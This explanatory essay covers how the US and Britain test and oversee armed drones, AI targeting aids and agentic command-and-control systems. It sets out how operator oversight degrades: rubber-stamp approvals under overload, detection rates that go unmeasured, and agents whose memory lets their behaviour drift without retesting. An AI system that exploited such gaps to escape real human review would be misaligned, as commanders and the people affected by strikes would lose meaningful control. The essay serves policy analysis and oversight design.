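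The hidden proposals can provide much evidence about the drone at little risk, if testers later learn what each target really was. Because the operator never sees the proposals, they provide no evidence about the detection rate. A drone could pass this step easily and still make the kind of mistake that people tend to miss.

Testers need to test operators again when the drone moves from desert to towns, even if they have already measured its failure rate in both places. After months of good proposals over desert, a crew may come to trust the drone more and then trust it just as much in towns, where it makes more mistakes. The Department of Defense expects certification by task to help people match their trust to each task. This may work if crews judge the drone separately on each task, but the students in Shaw's study, who supervised four similar drones, often failed to tell the reliable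 ones from the unreliable one.

The change from approval to veto is more serious, because the drone no longer waits when the operator is busy. Suppose she catches 80 per cent of the wrong engagements she examines, but can examine only 70 per cent of them before the drone fires. She then catches only 56 per cent of all wrong engagements. If 20 engagements in 1,000 are wrong, the number she fails to catch rises from 4 to about 9, although neither the software nor her judgement has become worse.

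The Department of Defense recommends that testers concentrate on whether the display helps operators make informed decisions when they must approve each action. If operators only monitor the system, testers should examine whether it detects problems and alerts them, and whether they respond effectively. Sparrow and colleagues add that experiments during development need actual operators or people very similar to them, because designers do not yet have a theory of how operators and autonomous systems should share work.

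The comparison with medical residents is limited because a hospital that promotes a resident too soon has one unprepared doctor, while an air force that approves faulty software may install it on every drone. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. Officials could reduce this risk by giving new authority to a few drones first and keeping those drones apart from units that would depend on them in an emergency.

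Officials also need rules for withdrawing authority. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stating in advance which changes or observations should lead to restrictions or new tests. For the drone, these could include a software update, a move to a new province, or an experienced crew missing a staged failure. The drone would then return to an earlier step until testers had remeasured its failure rate and the crew's detection rate.

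## Military rules and test guidance, and how far practice follows them

A test team that knows how to measure a crew's detection rate may still never do so unless an official has to see the result before the weapon enters service. The main US rules for approving autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

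Under these definitions, the armed drone is semi-autonomous if it waits for its operator to approve each target, and autonomous if it fires unless she vetoes the strike. It would also be autonomous if she told it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the department does not count a type of vehicle as a specific group.

### Human judgement and senior review

Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Paul Scharre, annotating the new text for the Washington research institute CNAS (2023), noted that the department had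 kept the phrase unchanged. The Arms Control Association observed that the department had again left the phrase undefined.

There is a case for leaving the required level of judgement flexible, since a crew facing a missile attack has seconds to decide and a crew planning a strike may have days. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems also argues that policy should avoid fixed metrics, because technology makes them outdated and people start working just to meet the number. But a tester cannot fail a weapon for allowing an inappropriate level of judgement until somebody defines the appropriate level. Each programme could set its own figure, such as stopping 90 per cent of wrong proposals, without putting a number in the general policy.

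Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that the weapon's interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to support human judgement. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, and the table shows how the exemptions apply to different versions of the drone.

| How the drone works | Category | Senior review |
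|---|---|---|
| Proposes a truck and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks trucks unless the operator vetoes | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Yes |
| Defends a staffed base against a mass drone attack while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, with a supervisor | No |
| Hunts for tanks with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Yes |

A Patriot battery that fires automatically at missiles attacking a base seems to fall under the same exemption as the third drone. The first drone is exempt because an operator formally selects each target. It remains semi-autonomous whether she catches 80 per cent of wrong proposals or 10 per cent, so a crew that starts approving proposals without checking them does not trigger a senior review.

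### Testing, training and retesting

The exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing. Testers must examine how a weapon performs against enemies who adapt to it, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by human error and by faulty interaction between people and machines. If an operator approves a wrong proposal, that can therefore count as a failure of the weapon system even if the software meets its specification. The department wants unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" but does not say what those levels are.

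The military services must certify that operators are trained in what the system can do and how to use it. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions. Certification is weaker evidence of that understanding than a test would be. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for instance, counted as fully trained.

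After the first operational test, engineers must test further changes to make sure these have not degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states. For the drone, the states might be searching, waiting for approval and attacking. An update that let it go straight from searching to attacking could require a new operational test of the whole system. An update that made the drone misidentify buses instead of tractors would not change the states, so testers might give it only a limited check even though it could mislead an experienced crew.

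The services must also watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that require more testing. A crew's detection rate could fall from 80 to 10 per cent without a change in either, while it uses the same software in the same province. Before fielding, the senior reviewers check that somebody will monitor changes in "use". That could include changes in the crew's behaviour, but the directive does not say so.

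The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing. Outsiders cannot easily check how officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

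### The order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that covers the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September 2026 deadline. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what the rules require.

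Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited new threats, lessons from fighting in Iran, and planned weapons such as a space-based interceptor meant to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He also said that policy should account for the different levels of risk that autonomous weapons carry.

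Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. His letter is not evidence that the department plans any of these changes.

### The September 2025 guidebook

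The directive requires realistic testing. The guidebook advises government test teams on how to do it but does not bind them. The Department of Defense considers trustworthiness easier to measure objectively than trust, which varies with a person's education, experience and personality. Testers should establish when the system works well, when it works badly and when its performance is unknown. The last category is easy to leave out of a report. If no one has tested the drone over snow, the crew should be told that its performance there is unknown, rather than given an average from other terrain.

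The department expects military leaders to manage differences in individual trust through education, training and operations. It is reasonable to leave this to leaders, since a test team cannot follow every crew for years. But testers could describe the drone accurately, and commanders could train the crew well, without anyone checking whether the crew's trust matches the testers' description. The guidebook does include methods for measuring trust in some cases.

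The department recommends different tests for each level of human involvement, and it stresses the moment when a system that has been acting alone needs a person's approval. Suppose the drone patrols by itself, then finds a vehicle and gives the operator 15 seconds to decide. If she has been answering radios and needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, the time runs out before she can make an informed decision, even though she has the authority to make it. A test that began with her already watching the video would not reveal this problem.

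The department acknowledges that its models and measures of human-autonomy teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The disappointing results of trust questionnaires support that judgement, but a test team can still count how many staged failures a crew catches.

Frequent software updates make even that count harder to keep current. The guidebook recommends continuous testing, in which automated tests check each small change to the software. These tests can check the drone's target recogniser overnight, but trials with crews can't be automated. If engineers release a new version every two weeks and a crew trial takes eight weeks, the software will be four versions ahead by the time the trial ends. Testers could reduce the problem by running full crew trials only for updates that change which mistakes the drone makes.

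### Decision aids that never fire

The guidebook excludes human decision aids that do not physically act. Suppose software at a headquarters searches satellite pictures for missile launchers and gives an officer a list of suspected sites. She approves some, and an aircraft bombs them. The guidebook does not cover this software because it does not physically act. The directive covers software that finds and prioritises targets as part of a weapon, but it does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

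A wrong entry on that list can kill as many people as a wrong proposal from the drone. The officer may also have less chance of catching it, because she sees a still picture taken hours earlier, while the drone's operator sees live video. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, and change its definition of an autonomous weapon to match. This would bring the list under the directive. It could also bring in a lot of ordinary intelligence software, leaving the senior officials who review weapons less time for each one.

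Guidance from two other bodies fills part of the gap. The directive makes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. In 2024 that office produced a framework for testing human-systems integration, or how well a system fits the people who use it, including their workload and their understanding of what it does. The framework covers AI-enabled capabilities in general, so testers can use it for the headquarters list. It helps them plan a test but does not set a detection rate that the officer must reach.

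The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which also sponsored the Army's trials with armed robots, issued a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons. It covers both the weapon's reliability and the operator's trust in it. It applies directly to a targeting aid only if the aid is built into a weapon. Testers could choose to use its methods for separate targeting software, because an officer who approves a list of targets from such software has much the same problem as a drone operator in deciding how far to trust the system.

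### When approval becomes routine

Some newer decision aids are agents, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and remembers earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

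Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices to find out whether such promises can be kept. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, in four groups: that testers can specify how the system may behave, that it stays stable, that testers can infer something about the whole system's behaviour from tests of its parts, and that people can supervise it. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. A test may therefore follow the required procedure and still give little reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

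Small errors can build up because each step supplies the input for the next. An agent that takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish correctly only about 82 per cent of the time. An agent with a memory also changes from week to week, even when no engineer changes its code. The directive's retesting rules depend on somebody noticing a change, so an agent that changes without a code update may not be retested.

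Richard and colleagues argue that agents can also make supervision harder by leaving operators with a poorer understanding of the system, more to supervise and less time to intervene, so an operator's presence does not prove that she is overseeing anything. One of their scenarios is titled "When approval becomes a rubber stamp".

A commander can end up approving options without a proper check even if she trusts the system no more than before. In this invented example, agents send her 60 options an hour, three of them wrong. A proper check takes four minutes, so she can check 15 and has to approve the other 45 without one. If she catches 90 per cent of the wrong options that she checks and none of the rest, her detection rate is about 22 per cent. The log would still record a human decision on all 60. If the agents sent only 15 options an hour, she could check every one and her detection rate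 would be 90 per cent.

An operator's checks may be less independent than they look. If the agent consulted only last month's satellite pictures of a building, and she checks its recommendation against the same pictures, the two will agree even if a family has since moved in. She needs a source that the agent did not choose. A test should include some cases in which the agent picked misleading sources and some in which it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones.

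Richard and colleagues do not assess whether current methods can show that supervision works. Showing this requires experiments with people, which were outside their review. They also point out that reliance can be calibrated only against a defined level of performance. For the remaining problems, they recommend narrower claims, dates or conditions on which evidence expires, and a named owner for any uncertainty that is left. An expiry date would also be useful for evidence about people. For example, an official could accept a crew's measured detection rate for six months and then require a retest with another staged failure.

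### The British alternative

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including software that only advises people. It requires major defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the use of AI. The headquarters list would clearly fall within its scope. A weapon that selected targets with simple hand-written rules might not, because JSP 936 covers weapons only if they use AI, but the American directive would still apply to it.

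| Document | Armed drone | Headquarters target list | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered | Not covered if separate from a weapon | Binding |
| September 2025 guidebook | Covered | Excluded | Advice |
| AI office's 2024 framework | Covered if it uses AI | Covered if it uses AI | Advice |
| April 2025 guidebook | Covered if it selects and attacks by itself | Not its subject | Advice |
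| JSP 936 | Covered if it uses AI | Covered if it uses AI | Binding in Britain |

The wider British scope does not show that British crews catch more mistakes. To find that out, researchers would have to give crews in both countries the same system and the same unexpected failures. Both governments have endorsed a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which the Department of Defense says 58 countries had joined by the time its guidebook came out. The declaration calls for rigorous testing across a system's life and for training that lets users understand its limits. Russia and China have not endorsed it.

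### Fewer testers and more weapons

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that oversees realistic testing independently of the programmes that buy weapons. The directive requires the Director to set standards for operational tests, approve the test plans of major programmes, judge whether the weapons the office oversees have met the standards, and decide what data programmes must collect after fielding.

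In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most operational tests themselves, so the tests did not stop. But the office now has about half as many people to check whether a trial used ordinary crews or included a staged failure that the crew did not expect. The staff numbers alone don't show how many faults the office will miss as a result.

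The military may have far more systems to test. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon asked for $55 billion in 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields uncrewed systems, up from $225 million in 2026. The yearly saving from the test office is about half of one per cent of that request.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats slowness as a greater risk than imperfect AI, and lists testing and certification among the areas where the department should remove obstacles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department also adopted a policy of requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A model can be too unreliable for a use that is lawful in principle. If vendors cannot rule out such uses by contract, the department's own testing has to identify them.

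In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. Such an audit can show that guidance is missing or that an office has not followed it, but it can show whether crews notice a system's errors only if the auditors also ask for detection rates.

Members of Congress raised the same worry twice in September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian effects of military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In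 Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported a letter from Democratic lawmakers who were concerned that the department had put adoption ahead of governance and that this might have led to faulty operations.

The witnesses' point fits the laboratory evidence, in which people often reversed correct decisions about a simulated strike after a machine disagreed at random. But testimony and a letter do not measure how often this happens in real headquarters. The department could provide better evidence by reporting how many AI-generated targets officers rejected, how long they spent on each, and how many approved targets later proved wrong.

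### Learning in use or testing first

Supporters of faster fielding make the serious argument that people can die while a useful system waits for approval. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth applied this reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials can grant interim approval when testing suggests a low or manageable risk, and must use test results that another service has already accepted. The memo also says that delivering a system counts as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance.

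Sharing test results makes sense for equipment, but less so for detection rates, which depend on the crew. If the Army has shown that a radar does not interfere with aircraft radios, the Navy gains little by repeating the test on identical equipment. But an Army crew that guards one base full-time may catch 80 per cent of false tracks, while sailors who have three other jobs catch far fewer.

Militaries can also learn things in combat that they won't learn on a test range, since enemies change their tactics and crews meet conditions that nobody thought to stage. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, relies heavily on this idea. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the project's leaders say they will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide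 which systems to grow and which to cut. They also promise not to declare systems ready "on paper".

Those who want testing first can reply that discovering a weapon's faults in use endangers the people near it. Some faults are also cheaper to fix before thousands of copies are in service.

Which approach leads to fewer deaths depends partly on how quickly users discover a fault. Suppose a counter-drone weapon would save two lives a month, so six more months of testing would lead to 12 deaths. The weapon also has a hidden fault that will kill one person a month until somebody finds it. The table shows the total expected deaths from the delay and the fault, counting soldiers and bystanders equally.

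| Time users need to find the fault | Field at once | Test first, and the test always finds the fault | Test first, with an even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 24 months | 24 | 12 | 24 |

Fielding at once is better if users find the fault in six months, but testing first is better if they need two years and the test is good. A poor test delays fielding without giving much protection, so a rule that only requires more months of testing could make things worse.

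Users find some faults quickly but may never find others. If a counter-drone weapon fails to fire, the enemy drone hits the base and everyone knows within minutes. If a target list contains a wrong entry, the strike may leave a crater and a report that a missile launcher has been destroyed. The officer who approved the entry may never learn of the mistake, and her trust in the system would then rise. Finding faults through use is therefore most promising where failures are obvious and limited, and least promising for the decision aids that the Pentagon's main test guidebook leaves out.

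Combat performance can be misleading for the same reason. Patriot would have scored very highly in 2003 in a competition that counted only successful interceptions, even though it shot down friendly aircraft. Project Agincourt's judges would need to count wrong attacks, and false targets that crews rejected, as carefully as hits.

It also matters who runs the tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Testers inside the command could reach units quickly and see how crews really use the equipment, but they would answer to a commander whose job is to get that equipment adopted. The provision was only in the Senate's version of the bill and might not become law.

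An independent office could check the command's record without delaying every system by examining a random sample of its strikes. If 5 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The examiners would need evidence from outside the system, such as later photographs or reports from people on the ground, because the log would show only how the system had classified the target.
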